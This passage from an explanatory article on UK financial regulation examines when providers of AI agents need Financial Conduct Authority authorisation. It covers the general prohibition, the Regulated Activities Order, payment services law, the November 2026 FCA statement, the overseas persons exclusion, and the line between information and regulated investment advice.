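# When an AI agent needs authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority

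## How UK financial licensing works and what the FCA said in November 2026

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses and supervises financial firms in the United Kingdom. It took over that work from the Financial Services Authority in 2013, is funded by fees from the firms it supervises, and answers to the Treasury and Parliament. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, also supervises banks and insurers. It oversees their financial soundness, while the FCA oversees how they treat customers. For most other financial businesses, such as mortgage brokers and payment apps, the FCA is the only licensing authority.

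On 24 November 2026 the FCA published a web page about AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions for a user, such as buying, applying or paying. The FCA told banks, technology companies and social media platforms that they may need its permission to offer some of these products. The page did not change the law, so whether an agent needs permission still depends mainly on a 2000 Act, a 2001 order and a set of 2017 regulations.

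### The general prohibition

The central rule is section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA). No person may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, "or purport to do so", without being either authorised or exempt. The Act calls this the general prohibition. "Person" includes companies, and "purport" covers a business that only claims to do regulated work. Breach is a criminal offence, according to the Act's official explanatory notes, and agreements that a business makes in the course of a breach may be unenforceable. Lexology's *The general prohibition* (2025), a guide for in-house lawyers and compliance teams, advises anyone launching a new financial product to consider the prohibition.

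Whether the prohibition in section 19 applies depends on what a business does, not on how it describes itself or whether a person, a spreadsheet or a language model does the work. The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need the FCA's permission and those that do not. Most of the difficulty with AI agents is deciding which side of that line a given function falls on.

Firms that already hold a licence also face limits, because they have permission only for specific activities. Section 20 of FSMA treats an authorised firm that acts outside its permission as having broken a requirement of the regulator. A consumer lender that adds investment advice to its chat agent therefore needs to check whether its permission covers that advice, even though it is already on the FCA's public register.

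### How the Regulated Activities Order works

Under FSMA, the Treasury decides which activities are regulated, and it lists them in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) Order 2001 (the Regulated Activities Order). Part II of the order lists kinds of activity, such as advising, arranging deals or managing assets, and Part III lists kinds of investment. Under article 4, an activity is regulated when it is of a kind listed in Part II, someone carries it on by way of business, and it relates to a Part III investment that is "applicable to that activity".

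"Investment" has a much broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers bank deposits, insurance policies, mortgages and consumer credit agreements as well as securities. *A Practical Guide to Perimeter Guidance on Regulated Activities (PERG)* (Caws, 2026) gives shares, debentures, warrants and units in funds as examples of securities.

Part II of the order covers advising on the merits of buying a particular investment, and Part III includes shares. A provider is therefore carrying on a regulated activity if, by way of business, its agent recommends that a user buy shares in a particular company. The provider needs no permission for the agent to recommend gold coins, because they are not in Part III, even if the conversation is otherwise the same and the user could lose as much money.

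The closing words of article 4 also matter, because an investment can be listed for one activity but not for another. Deposits are in Part III because banks take deposits, but the order does not pair an ordinary deposit with advising, so recommending a plain savings account is not regulated investment advice. An agent provider has to check that the order pairs the activity with the investment, because both can be listed without being paired.

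A few regulated activities do not need to involve an investment. One is providing credit information services, which concern a person's financial standing and include helping people to find out and correct what credit reference agencies hold about them. The order also contains exclusions, which take conduct out of an activity it would otherwise fall within. Technology companies naturally try to rely on the exclusion for businesses that merely provide the means for the parties to a deal to communicate with each other.

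### Payments have their own law

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 govern moving money for a customer, which is generally not a regulated activity under the order. The regulations have their own list of services, their own exclusions and a ban on providing those services without the right status. Two of the listed services are clearly relevant to agents. In payment initiation, a business instructs a payment from an account its customer holds elsewhere. In an account information service, a business gathers data from such accounts and shows the customer the result.

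The two bodies of law apply separately, so a provider whose agent does nothing listed in the Regulated Activities Order can still break the law on payments. Likewise, a business that the FCA has authorised as a payment institution is not automatically an "authorised person" under FSMA, and cannot give investment advice under its payments licence.

### Authorisation, registration and exemption

Authorisation is the FCA's permission to carry on named activities. An applicant under FSMA must meet minimum standards, the Threshold Conditions, which cover matters such as its resources, its business model and whether the people running it are suitable. *What happens if you're not FCA authorised for regulated activities*, a guide for small businesses by the law firm Sprintlaw, says firms whose core service is regulated should expect to need authorisation or registration before they go live. Its examples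 are payment services, consumer credit, insurance distribution and investment services. Once authorised, a firm must follow the parts of the FCA's rulebook, the Handbook, that apply to its business.

Registration is a lighter status for particular kinds of business. Under the payments regulations, it is open to small payment institutions, whose turnover must stay below a set limit, and to businesses whose only payment service is providing account information. Cryptoasset exchanges and custodians currently register under the money laundering regulations, but this registration is being phased out. From 25 October 2027, new legislation will make a range of cryptoasset business regulated activity, and the FCA explained in a consultation paper that businesses carrying it on will need to apply for authorisation first.

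An exemption allows a particular person or business to carry out regulated activities without being authorised. It is often confused with an exclusion, which puts an activity outside the perimeter regardless of who carries it out. The most common commercial example of an exempt business is the appointed representative, which operates under a contract with an authorised firm that takes responsibility for its regulated work. Separate provisions cover solicitors, accountants and some other professionals whose financial work is incidental to their main job.

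### PERG, the regulator's view of the boundary

The FCA publishes a Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG) that explains what the regulator thinks the legislation covers, often with worked examples. Chapter 2 deals with authorisation in general, chapter 8 with financial promotions and chapter 15 with payment services.

PERG is guidance, and a court is free to disagree with it. It is still very useful in practice, because the FCA undertakes to treat a person who follows it, in the circumstances it was written for, as having complied with the requirement in question. That undertaking cannot take away the rights of a customer who sues. PERG is also updated after the law it explains. In the cryptoasset consultation, for example, the FCA proposes new PERG text to describe activities that the Treasury's regulations create. The statute may therefore already cover a provider's novel product when PERG has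 no example close enough to help.

### The statement of 24 November 2026

The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects a shift to delegated financial services, and UK regulators addressed personal AI agents, which act for an individual, twice shortly before the page appeared. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings the FCA together with the competition, data protection and communications regulators. On 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November, the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about the same products, and the DRCF (2026) published the letter that day. They wrote that some developers had come forward early, but that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore (2026) quotes this passage in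 *Latest Agentic Score*, a post that names Meta's Muse as an example of such an agent. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, which relies on two published summaries of the letter, reports that the regulators want firms to check before launch whether they need authorisation or registration, and to assess later changes to the product against the same requirements.

Eight days later, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), addressed to "firms, technology providers and social media platforms". Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. The FCA reported that financial firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, and that it is already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to UK consumers. It accepted that agents can widen access to financial tools,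 but worried that AI could also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", making it less clear what protections consumers have. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes this warning.

The FCA said that firms that already hold a licence, and their senior managers, remain responsible for an AI system whether the firm built it or bought it. Albu reports that the FCA expects these firms to understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls will work in real time and under stress. It also wants them to prepare for customers who use their own agents. This raises the questions of how a bank can establish that it is dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed the agent to do. It also raises the questions of whether the bank should accept a payment that an agent instructs, or one from a digital wallet that an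 agent controls, and who bears the loss if the payment goes wrong.

The FCA warned technology providers and social media platforms more plainly that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, since Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it later. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that begins by presenting financial information and later acquires functions that bring it inside the perimeter. This is probably the most useful point on the page for anyone running a software product, because a new feature can create a need for authorisation. A company that took sound legal advice on its first version may have no process for seeking advice again when the product changes.

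An AI agent can put its provider in breach of the law even if it has no access to anyone's money. The FCA's list of activities that may require authorisation includes financial advice and financial promotions, and a business can do either with words alone. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) draws the line later, where an agent stops giving information and starts initiating transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. This fairly describes what worries the FCA most, but it is a poor test of whether the law requires authorisation.

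The list has five items, and they come from different pieces of legislation.

| Activity on the FCA's list | Where the law is | What a provider would usually need |
|---|---|---|
| Payment services | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Authorisation or registration under those regulations |
| Financial promotions | FSMA, section 21 | Authorisation, an authorised firm's approval of the promotion, or an exemption |
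| "Authorised information services" (probably account information services) | Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Registration, if it provides no other payment service |
| Credit broking or intermediation | Regulated Activities Order | Authorisation under FSMA |
| Financial advice | Regulated Activities Order, under several headings according to the product | Authorisation under FSMA |

Albu's report gives the third item as "authorised information services", a category that does not exist in UK financial law. The FCA very likely wrote "account information services", which is a defined payment service and fits a list that begins with payments. It is less likely to have meant credit information services. The difference matters because an account information business may need only registration, while credit information services need authorisation under FSMA. The press wording is therefore not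 a reliable basis for classifying a product.

Financial promotions fit the phrase "may require authorisation" only loosely, for a different reason. A promotion, broadly an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity, is not itself a regulated activity. Section 21 of FSMA restricts promotions separately, and an unauthorised business can lawfully communicate one if a suitable authorised firm has approved the content.

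### What standing the statement has

Albu calls the page guidance, which it is in the everyday sense, but it does not create any rules. The FCA makes rules through formal instruments, normally after consultation, and publishes them in the Handbook. Even a formal FCA rule could not add an activity to the Regulated Activities Order, because amending the order is up to the Treasury. A court deciding whether an agent provider had broken the general prohibition would start from the Act and the order, and would not have to defer to the web page. The FCA also plans to update the page regularly, so a provider that relies on a passage from it would benefit from keeping a dated copy.

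Licensed firms already owe the duties the page describes, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. For these firms, the page explains how the FCA will apply existing rules to agents. A technology company outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter doesn't owe the FCA these duties, but it is still bound by the legislation, and the FCA is ready to use its powers against unlicensed business. The FCA also asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate. No FCA rule appears to require unregulated providers to supply these disclaimers, though consumer protection law may.

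On 30 November the FCA outlined "good and poor practice" for firms and called for clear limits on what agents may do (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Separate guidance for consumers, described by Business Quarter, covers ways to give an agent authority, such as approving each transaction or setting limits in advance. The FCA is also planning an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, technology providers and policymakers, and points developers to its AI Lab for help with testing, but none of these measures changes the legal questions.

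### The questions in order

The FCA's *PERG 2.2 Introduction* sets out a standard sequence of questions for anyone who thinks they may need authorisation. In the version on the PRA Rulebook site, the questions are whether the activity is by way of business, whether it involves specified investments, whether it is a regulated activity and whether it takes place in the UK. Another question, about managing occupational pension schemes, will rarely concern an agent provider. Exclusions and exemptions come after these questions.

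PERG's questions are all in the first person ("Will I be carrying on my activities…"), so readers can answer them only if they know which activities are their own. With an AI agent, that is often the hardest part to work out. The questions also deal with FSMA authorisation, so payments and promotions need separate questions. The list below is adapted for an agent provider.

1. Which business is carrying on the activity: the agent provider, the developer of the underlying model, a financial firm behind the product, or more than one of them?
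2. Does that business act by way of business? An agent that is free to use can still meet this test if the provider earns money from it in some other way.
3. Taking each function of the agent separately, does it match an activity in the Regulated Activities Order and, where the order requires one, an investment that goes with that activity?
4. Does the activity take place in the UK, for legal purposes, if the company or its servers are abroad?
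5. Does an exclusion cover what the agent does in practice, as opposed to what its terms of service describe?
6. If no exclusion applies, is the business an exempt person for this activity?
7. Does any function amount to a payment service under the 2017 regulations? A provider has to ask this even if nothing the agent does is in the Regulated Activities Order.
8. Could anything the agent tells its users be a financial promotion, and if so, who has approved it or which exemption applies?
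9. Which permission or registration would cover every function that remains, does the business already hold it, and which planned features would change any of these answers?

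## Whose activity it is, and whether it takes place in the UK

An AI agent cannot hold an FCA licence or break the general prohibition, because section 19 of FSMA applies only to persons, meaning human beings, companies and other bodies such as partnerships. If an agent recommends a fund or fills in a loan application and that amounts to a regulated activity, some person is carrying it on. FSMA has no special rule for identifying that person when software did the work. A court would apply the ordinary words "carry on" to the facts, and no UK court appears to have done so yet for an AI agent.

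Suppose a user in Leeds tells an agent to find a cheaper car loan. One company developed the model, and a second sells the agent as an app. The agent looks up loans on a third company's comparison site, then sends an application to a bank. More than one of these businesses may need permission, because each may be carrying on a different activity. The most useful evidence of who is carrying on an activity is who controls the function, who has the contract with the user and who gets paid for it, though none of these is a statutory test.

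### The candidates

The agent provider, here the app company, is usually the one most likely to be carrying on the activity. It decides which tools the agent can use, writes the instructions for handling a request about loans, and can switch the function off. The user has accepted its terms, and it earns money from the user's custom. The answer is less clear if the app company buys a finished agent from a supplier and adds its own brand, because the supplier then controls the function while the app company has the contract and the revenue. The app company is still more likely to be carrying on the activity because it offers the service to the public. However, a supplier that runs the service from day to day, for instance by choosing which lenders appear, could be carrying on the activity itself.

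A model developer that only sells access to its model is much less likely to need authorisation. It charges by the volume of text, whatever the subject. It has no contract with the agent's user and may not know that the agent has a loan function. This changes if the developer takes a share of the commission or builds a loan-finding component for its customers. Many developers also sell their own consumer apps, and a developer that does so is the agent provider for that app.

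The comparison site probably has FCA permission already, as a credit broker or an insurance intermediary. That permission does not cover the app company unless the company becomes the site's appointed representative. Whose activity it is depends on how much the agent does with the site's results. If the agent opens the site's ranking and the user applies there, most of the activity belongs to the site. If the agent re-ranks the loans, picks one and sends the application, the app company has added functions that the site does not control. Some agents let users install tools from outside suppliers. The activity is then more likely to be the supplier's, but less so if the agent provider selects the tools or is paid to promote them.

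The bank carries on its own lending, whether a person or an AI agent sends the application. Receiving an application does not make the bank responsible, for licensing purposes, for the recommendation that led to it. The FCA's questions to banks about accepting instructions from agents concern the banks' own duties as licensed firms, and a bank's answers do not license the agent provider. If the bank puts the agent in its own app, however, the bank is offering the service and needs to check that its permission covers what the agent does.

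Providers will often prefer to treat the activity as the user's. People who manage their own money need no permission, since they are not doing it by way of business, and nobody thinks that a spreadsheet's maker is a credit broker because a customer used it to compare loans. The spreadsheet comparison fits someone who downloads a model, writes the instructions and runs the agent at home with their own accounts, but it fits poorly when a company hosts and updates an app that it designed to find loans.

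An activity is not the user's alone just because the agent carries it out on the user's behalf. Terms of service may describe the agent's role that way, and the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* defines agentic AI in much the same way. Acting on someone's behalf can help to decide whether that person is bound by a loan agreement or a purchase, but not who needs authorisation. A stockbroker also acts on a client's behalf and instructions, and "dealing in investments as agent" is itself an activity in the Regulated Activities Order.

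### What the regulators' two sentences settle

The FCA warned in November that a business cannot avoid authorisation by labelling itself a technology provider. FSMA has no separate category for technology companies. Albu reports that the FCA advised technology providers and social media platforms to assess what their agents actually do.

The sentence does not mean that every technology provider needs authorisation, since a company that supplies a model, a server or a payment button may in fact be just a technology provider. The FCA also left open how to divide an agent's work between several companies. It acknowledged that the legal questions can be difficult where language models use personalised context, and Stan reads this as an admission that such context can make the questions harder.

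The DRCF's position is that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the business that deploys it. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that the agent chose the action and nobody at the company did. A provider that gives an agent freedom to act has chosen to offer a service with that freedom. This also fits existing law, because a company has never needed a human employee to approve each transaction to be carrying on a business.

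"Deployer", however, is not a term in FSMA or the Regulated Activities Order. In the car loan example, it could mean the app company, a bank that offers the app to its customers, or a person who runs the agent at home. The DRCF also speaks for four regulators, so "responsibility" covers data protection and consumer law as well as financial licensing. A business can be fully responsible for what its agent does without needing a licence, if the agent does nothing that requires one.

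The difficult case is an agent that can operate any website, because it can complete a loan application if a user asks, even if its provider never built a loan function. The provider can fairly say that it sells a general tool and the user chose this use. Its position gets worse once it knows from its records that users regularly apply for credit this way, leaves the capability on, and starts to advertise or improve it. Neither regulator has said at what point in that sequence the provider begins to carry on the activity.

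### By way of business

An activity needs authorisation only if the person carries it on "by way of business". In PERG, the FCA treats this as a matter of judgement, based on the activity's continuity, commercial element, scale and proportion to the person's unregulated activities. No single factor is likely to be conclusive. The FCA's Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, explains the phrase as "continuously and for commercial purposes", which is a fair summary but more definite than the legal test.

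A separate Treasury order of 2001 also varies the "by way of business" test by activity. For most investment activities, including advising and arranging, a person meets the test only if they carry on "the business of engaging in" the activity, which the FCA regards as narrower than the ordinary test. For insurance distribution, including advising on and arranging policies, a person meets it only if they act for remuneration. Credit broking falls under the ordinary test.

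An agent that is free to use can satisfy all of these versions, depending on how the provider makes its money:

- **Commission.** A payment for each loan or policy is the clearest case, because the provider earns money directly from the financial activity. For insurance, it is hard to see how a provider could take commission and deny that it received remuneration.
- **Advertising.** The user pays nothing, but the service is still commercial. The connection to finance is closer if lenders pay to appear higher in the agent's results than if the agent carries general advertisements.
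- **Subscription.** One monthly fee may cover email, travel and shopping as well as finance. The provider can argue that finance is a small part of what it sells, and for investments that it is not in the business of advising at all. That argument loses much of its force if the provider sells the investment function as a paid extra.

A free trial may still count as a business before it has any revenue, because a company building up a customer base has a commercial purpose and may have many users from the first day. A hobbyist who publishes an agent's code and earns nothing from it can argue strongly that they are not running a business, at least until they start hosting the agent for other people.

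The business test matters most for general-purpose products, where financial questions may be a tiny share of use but still number in the millions. The small share makes the provider less likely to meet the test, but the high volume makes it more likely. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, recommended that the FCA examine how the test applies to general-purpose tools, so a provider that concludes it does not meet the test should not treat the question as settled.

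### Foreign providers

The general prohibition covers regulated activities "in the United Kingdom". The FCA explains in chapter 2.4 of PERG that a person abroad may carry on an activity in the UK without a place of business there, for example over the internet. A US company whose agent serves users in Leeds therefore cannot rely on having its servers and staff in California to avoid the prohibition.

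Section 418 of FSMA sets out cases in which an activity counts as taking place in the UK even if it otherwise would not. One is when a company has its registered office in the UK and a UK office is responsible for the day-to-day management of the activity. A London start-up that offers an agent only to customers in Spain may therefore need UK permission. Another is when a company with its head office abroad carries on the activity from an establishment it maintains in the UK. Section 418 only adds to the activities that count, so a US provider that fits none of its cases still has to consider whether it is carrying on the activity in the UK in the ordinary sense.

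The new cryptoasset regime, which starts in October 2027, will apply a wider rule that treats certain cryptoasset services to UK consumers as taking place in the UK wherever the provider is.

A foreign provider that is active in the UK may still be able to use the overseas persons exclusion in article 72 of the Regulated Activities Order. The provider must not carry on, or offer to carry on, the relevant kinds of investment activity from a permanent place of business in the UK. A London office that runs the investment service would rule out the exclusion, but one that only does research need not. The exclusion also depends on the activity, and it can apply in two ways. In the first, the provider deals or arranges with the involvement of an authorised or exempt firm. In the second, the business results from a "legitimate approach", meaning that the customer came to the provider unprompted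 or the provider attracted the customer without breaching the restriction on financial promotions.

| Activity | Involvement of an authorised or exempt firm | Legitimate approach |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or selling investments as the customer's agent | Can be enough | Can be enough |
| Arranging deals in investments | Can be enough, on conditions | Not enough |
| Advising on investments | Not enough | Can be enough |
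| Managing investments | No exclusion under article 72 | No exclusion under article 72 |
| Credit broking | No exclusion under article 72 | No exclusion under article 72 |

A US provider serving UK consumers has several reasons not to assume that the article 72 exclusion applies. Its agent will probably perform more than one function, and the exclusion may cover the advice but not the loan application that follows. The exclusion also has no effect on the Payment Services Regulations. The restriction on financial promotions covers communications from abroad that are capable of having an effect in the UK, so an unapproved advertisement to UK users for an agent that picks shares could breach it. If it did, advice to customers who responded to the advertisement would not result from a legitimate approach.

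The same problem can arise inside the app. Suppose a UK user signs up unprompted, and a month later the agent messages them to say that now is a good time to buy a particular fund. If that message is an unlawful promotion, the provider may lose the exclusion for the advice that follows, even though the user's first approach was unsolicited. An agent that starts conversations is riskier in this respect than one that only answers. Having an authorised firm approve the promotions can preserve the exclusion for advice, but it is difficult to approve in advance what a language model will write.

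Whether a company with no UK presence needs permission does not depend on whether the FCA could take effective action against it.

### Whether the perimeter suits AI

Mills drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the activity-based perimeter "remains broadly sound". His main reason was that the same tests apply whatever technology a firm uses, and whether it is a bank, a technology company or "even a dentist". Respondents mostly wanted clarity about the existing system rather than a new one.

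Mills was less comfortable about where the perimeter leaves general-purpose AI. These products can shape a consumer's decision without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, so the consumer may have no protection if the decision goes badly. Licensed firms told the review that their rules prevent them from offering similarly personalised support. Mills also expected referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing" to make unlicensed services look more like licensed ones over time. About 26% of consumers in the review's research trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. In a separate FCA-commissioned survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly identified that they would have no formal route to recourse over a general-purpose tool's advice on investment options, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

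This criticism is stronger for a chatbot than for an agent that acts. A chatbot can influence someone's choice of pension in many small ways, none of which is obviously advice. An agent that submits a loan application or places an order for shares leaves a record of a particular act, and the law already has categories for acts of that kind. It is harder to decide which company performed the act. Mills likewise warned that accountability may become harder to trace across connected AI systems and outside model suppliers.

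His first recommendation was that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose language models outside the perimeter and finish the review within three to six months. Six months from publication on 6 July 2026 is 6 January 2027. The review would examine how PERG, the business test and the rules on promotions and arranging apply to AI products. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the law, or leave things as they are.

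For the longer term, Mills suggested that the FCA seek new powers. One option was direct power under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury put a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. He also suggested giving the FCA and other regulators direct powers under the digital markets and consumer legislation that the Competition and Markets Authority enforces. Such powers would let the FCA deal with a particular practice by AI companies without licensing the companies.

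The FCA did not adopt these proposals when it published them. According to the minutes of its June meeting, the board wanted further reflection and asked its executives to consider the recommendations over the summer and then return (FCA, 2026). Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a fuller response on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but does not identify the seventh or mention a date for the perimeter review. Its report therefore does not establish that the FCA has committed to moving the perimeter.

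Rusu announced work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents acting on customers' behalf. The framework is meant to cover identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, and the FCA set no deadline. A shared way to record who authorised an agent would make it easier to prove whose activity it was, but would not change who needs permission. The FCA maintained that general-purpose chatbots are outside its remit. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*

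Before the Mills Review, UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) put the views of its members in retail banking, payments and financial technology to the DRCF. Reactions to the review, collected in International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, were favourable. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, wanted any change to maintain "a level playing field for regulated firms". The Investment Association, the fund managers' trade body, asked for "practical expectations and tools". It also welcomed what it called the FCA's "commitment to secure the perimeter", though the FCA had made no such commitment at that point.

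A level playing field could mean licensing more AI companies, or letting licensed firms give more personalised help under lighter rules. Mills left both options open. He wanted the perimeter review to look at AI products that resemble advice, and suggested that the FCA might later relax the limits on what firms can offer individuals if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors. The first option might require an agent provider to get a licence for a product that needs none today, while the second would mainly make a licence more useful to have.

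Mills thought the FCA could provide early clarity through guidance, without legislation. A few worked examples in PERG would greatly help a provider unsure whether its agent is arranging a deal or only passing on information.

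## When an agent's answers become regulated advice or a financial promotion

Article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order makes advising on investments a regulated activity, and section 21 of FSMA restricts financial promotions. An agent's answer to its user can fall under both, so the provider has to check it against each.

### The test for investment advice

Article 53, in Part II of the order ("Specified Activities"), covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. An answer that lacks any one of these elements is outside the article.

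The advice must be about a particular investment. "Buy the Harbour Global fund" (an invented name) meets this test, but "put some money into global shares" does not, because it refers only to a type of asset. The product must also be a security, a structured deposit or what the order calls a relevant investment, which includes insurance policies and derivatives. An agent can identify a product without naming it, for example by replying that now is a good time to buy when the user has been asking about one fund.

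The answer must also deal with the merits of the transaction. In PERG, the FCA distinguishes advice, which involves an element of opinion and amounts to recommending a course of action, from information, which consists of facts and figures. Facts can still amount to advice if the agent selects them in a way that steers the user. An agent that lists only a fund's three best years is in effect recommending the fund.

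The FCA's Handbook glossary covers advice on buying, selling, holding, exchanging or redeeming an investment, and on whether to exercise certain rights that come with it. Telling a worried user to keep their shares can therefore be regulated advice. Telling them which share-dealing app is cheapest generally isn't, because that concerns where to buy shares rather than which shares to buy.

Finally, the user must receive the advice as an investor or potential investor, or as someone acting for one. A student who wants a company valued for an essay does not meet this condition, and the provider of a general chatbot can argue that many of its users don't either. That argument is much harder to make about a user who asks "should I buy this?" An agent that picks and buys a fund without consulting the user may give no advice, but its provider may then be managing investments, which also needs authorisation.

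### Five sample answers

Suppose a user asks an agent for help investing £10,000. The table shows five possible answers and whether each would require the provider to have permission to advise on investments, assuming the provider meets the business test and no exclusion applies.

| Kind of answer | Sample answer | Unauthorised provider | Firm authorised for another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "The Harbour Global fund charges 0.22% a year and holds about 1,500 shares." | No | No |
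| Generic advice | "You won't need this money for 20 years, so consider shares rather than cash." | No | No |
| Filtering by the user's criteria | "Nine funds match what you asked for: global shares, charges under 0.3% and no tobacco companies." | Usually no | Usually no |
| Advice on a product, but not personal | "The Harbour Global fund is a good buy at its current price." | Yes | No |
| Personal recommendation | "You have no debts and 20 years to invest, so put the £10,000 into the Harbour Global fund." | Yes | Yes |

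Advice falls within article 53 only if it recommends a particular product. The generic advice in the table is therefore outside the article, even though it takes account of the user's circumstances. The advice that is not personal takes no account of those circumstances, but an unauthorised provider still needs authorisation to give it. Commentators often put the boundary instead at the point where an answer takes account of the user. *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary* (Davies, 2026) contrasts an AI that explains an ISA, a type of tax-free account, with one that analyses a person's finances, objectives and attitude to risk. This contrast is a useful warning, but it is not the legal test.

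Filtering is the hardest of the five to classify. A search form that applies the user's own criteria and shows every match involves no opinion. An agent usually does more. If the user asks for "something ethical and not too risky", the agent has to decide which funds are ethical and how much risk is too much, which is closer to advice than applying a tick-box filter. Showing only three of nine matches, or describing one as the best fit, is also closer to advice. In its guidance on questionnaires and decision trees, the FCA looks at the process as a whole, so a series of harmless questions that ends with a single product can amount to advice. A provider can reduce the risk of giving advice by showing the user the criteria, letting the user change them, and listing every match in a neutral order such as price.

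### Why licensed firms face a narrower test

One provider needs advice permission to give the fourth sample answer and another does not, because of an amendment to article 53 that took effect in January 2018. Firms that are "appropriately authorised" under the order need the permission only for personal recommendations. The government made the change after a review of the advice market, so that licensed firms would give customers more help without fear of accidentally giving regulated advice. It kept the wider test for everyone else so the FCA could act against unlicensed businesses that push investments.

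A firm is appropriately authorised if it has FSMA permission for any regulated activity in the order other than advising on investments or agreeing to do so. A bank qualifies because it has permission to take deposits, and on the wording, so does a business whose only permission is for credit broking. A payment institution does not qualify, because its authorisation is not under FSMA. An appointed representative is exempt rather than authorised, so the wider test appears to apply to it too. Its contract with the authorised firm therefore needs to cover all the advice its AI agent gives.

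A personal recommendation is a recommendation to take a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular investment. It must also be either "presented as suitable for the person to whom it is made" or based on a consideration of that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public is not personal, so a bank can publish a list of favourite funds on its website without making a personal recommendation. This exception is unlikely to cover an answer that an agent writes for one customer in a private conversation, although the answer could still fail to be personal for other reasons.

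The FCA calls the remaining category *non-personal recommendation advice* in its glossary. The term covers advice that would fall within article 53 if the concession for authorised firms did not exist. The FCA can therefore refer to such advice in its rules even when a firm needs no permission to give it. A bank whose agent comments on funds still owes its customers the Consumer Duty.

Two companies can therefore deploy the same model with the same instructions and need different permissions. A bank's agent may tell customers that a particular fund looks expensive, but an unlicensed start-up needs authorisation to run the same feature as a business, even if the agent knows nothing about the person asking. Start-ups that copy a bank's compliance notes can easily miss this. The FCA's Mills Review describes regulated advice as "personal recommendations based on individual circumstances". That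 is roughly the test for authorised firms, but it is too narrow for the unauthorised AI companies the review was discussing.

### Targeted support

Since April 2026, licensed firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between general guidance and individual advice. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (Providing Targeted Support) (Amendment)* (2026) explains that a Treasury order added this as a new regulated activity, article 55A. A firm that provides targeted support is not also advising on investments. The order took full effect on 6 April, but the FCA could grant permissions from 23 February, according to the law firm CMS's note *HM Treasury* (2026).

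In targeted support, a firm helps customers with decisions about pensions and investments by making a recommendation designed for a group with common characteristics. A bank might suggest the same ready-made investment fund to all customers who have held more than £20,000 in cash for two years and have no expensive debts. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional advice, and the new activity is meant to reach some of the others at a lower cost.

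An agent could deliver targeted support by checking whether a customer belongs to a group and presenting the suggestion the firm has prepared for that group. The firm would need to stop the agent adapting the suggestion to other things it knows about the customer, because a suggestion written for an individual could become a personal recommendation. This restriction removes much of the reason to use a language model. Mills noted that general-purpose chatbots can produce suggestions that are far more personal than targeted support allows.

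Targeted support is a regulated activity that needs its own permission, so a provider cannot avoid the need for authorisation by dividing users into groups.

### Mortgages, pensions and insurance

The order has separate articles for advice on some other products, and their tests differ from the one for shares and funds. The FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments* says that the guidance on article 53 does not cover several of these activities.

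Article 53A covers advice on **mortgages** given to a borrower or potential borrower, on the merits of entering into a particular regulated mortgage or changing its terms. "Take Harbour Bank's five-year fix" is advice, but "a five-year fixed rate would suit you" is generic. The article has no concession for firms authorised for other activities, so a bank needs the right permission even if its mortgage advice isn't a personal recommendation. A separate article covers advice on certain other loans for buying land or property, but only if it is a personal recommendation.

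**Pensions** can involve two articles. A personal pension counts as a security, so advice to buy a particular one falls under article 53. Article 53E covers advice on giving up safeguarded benefits, such as a guaranteed income from a salary-linked scheme, in exchange for flexible benefits. The advice need not name the new pension, so an agent that only tells a user to transfer out of their salary-linked pension may be giving regulated advice, even though equally general advice about shares would be safe. The order excludes pensions guidance from the Money and Pensions Service, a public body, and the organisations it makes arrangements with, but other providers can't use that exclusion by calling their service guidance.

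Advice on **insurance** comes under article 53 itself. The FCA's glossary includes both general insurance, such as travel cover, and policies that pay out on death or illness. An agent that earns commission by recommending a particular travel policy while booking a flight can therefore be "advising on investments".

The order also covers debt counselling, which includes advising a borrower about paying off debts under a credit agreement, even if the adviser recommends no product. An agent that manages a household budget could be doing this if it tells a user which credit card to pay off first.

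### The exclusion for publications

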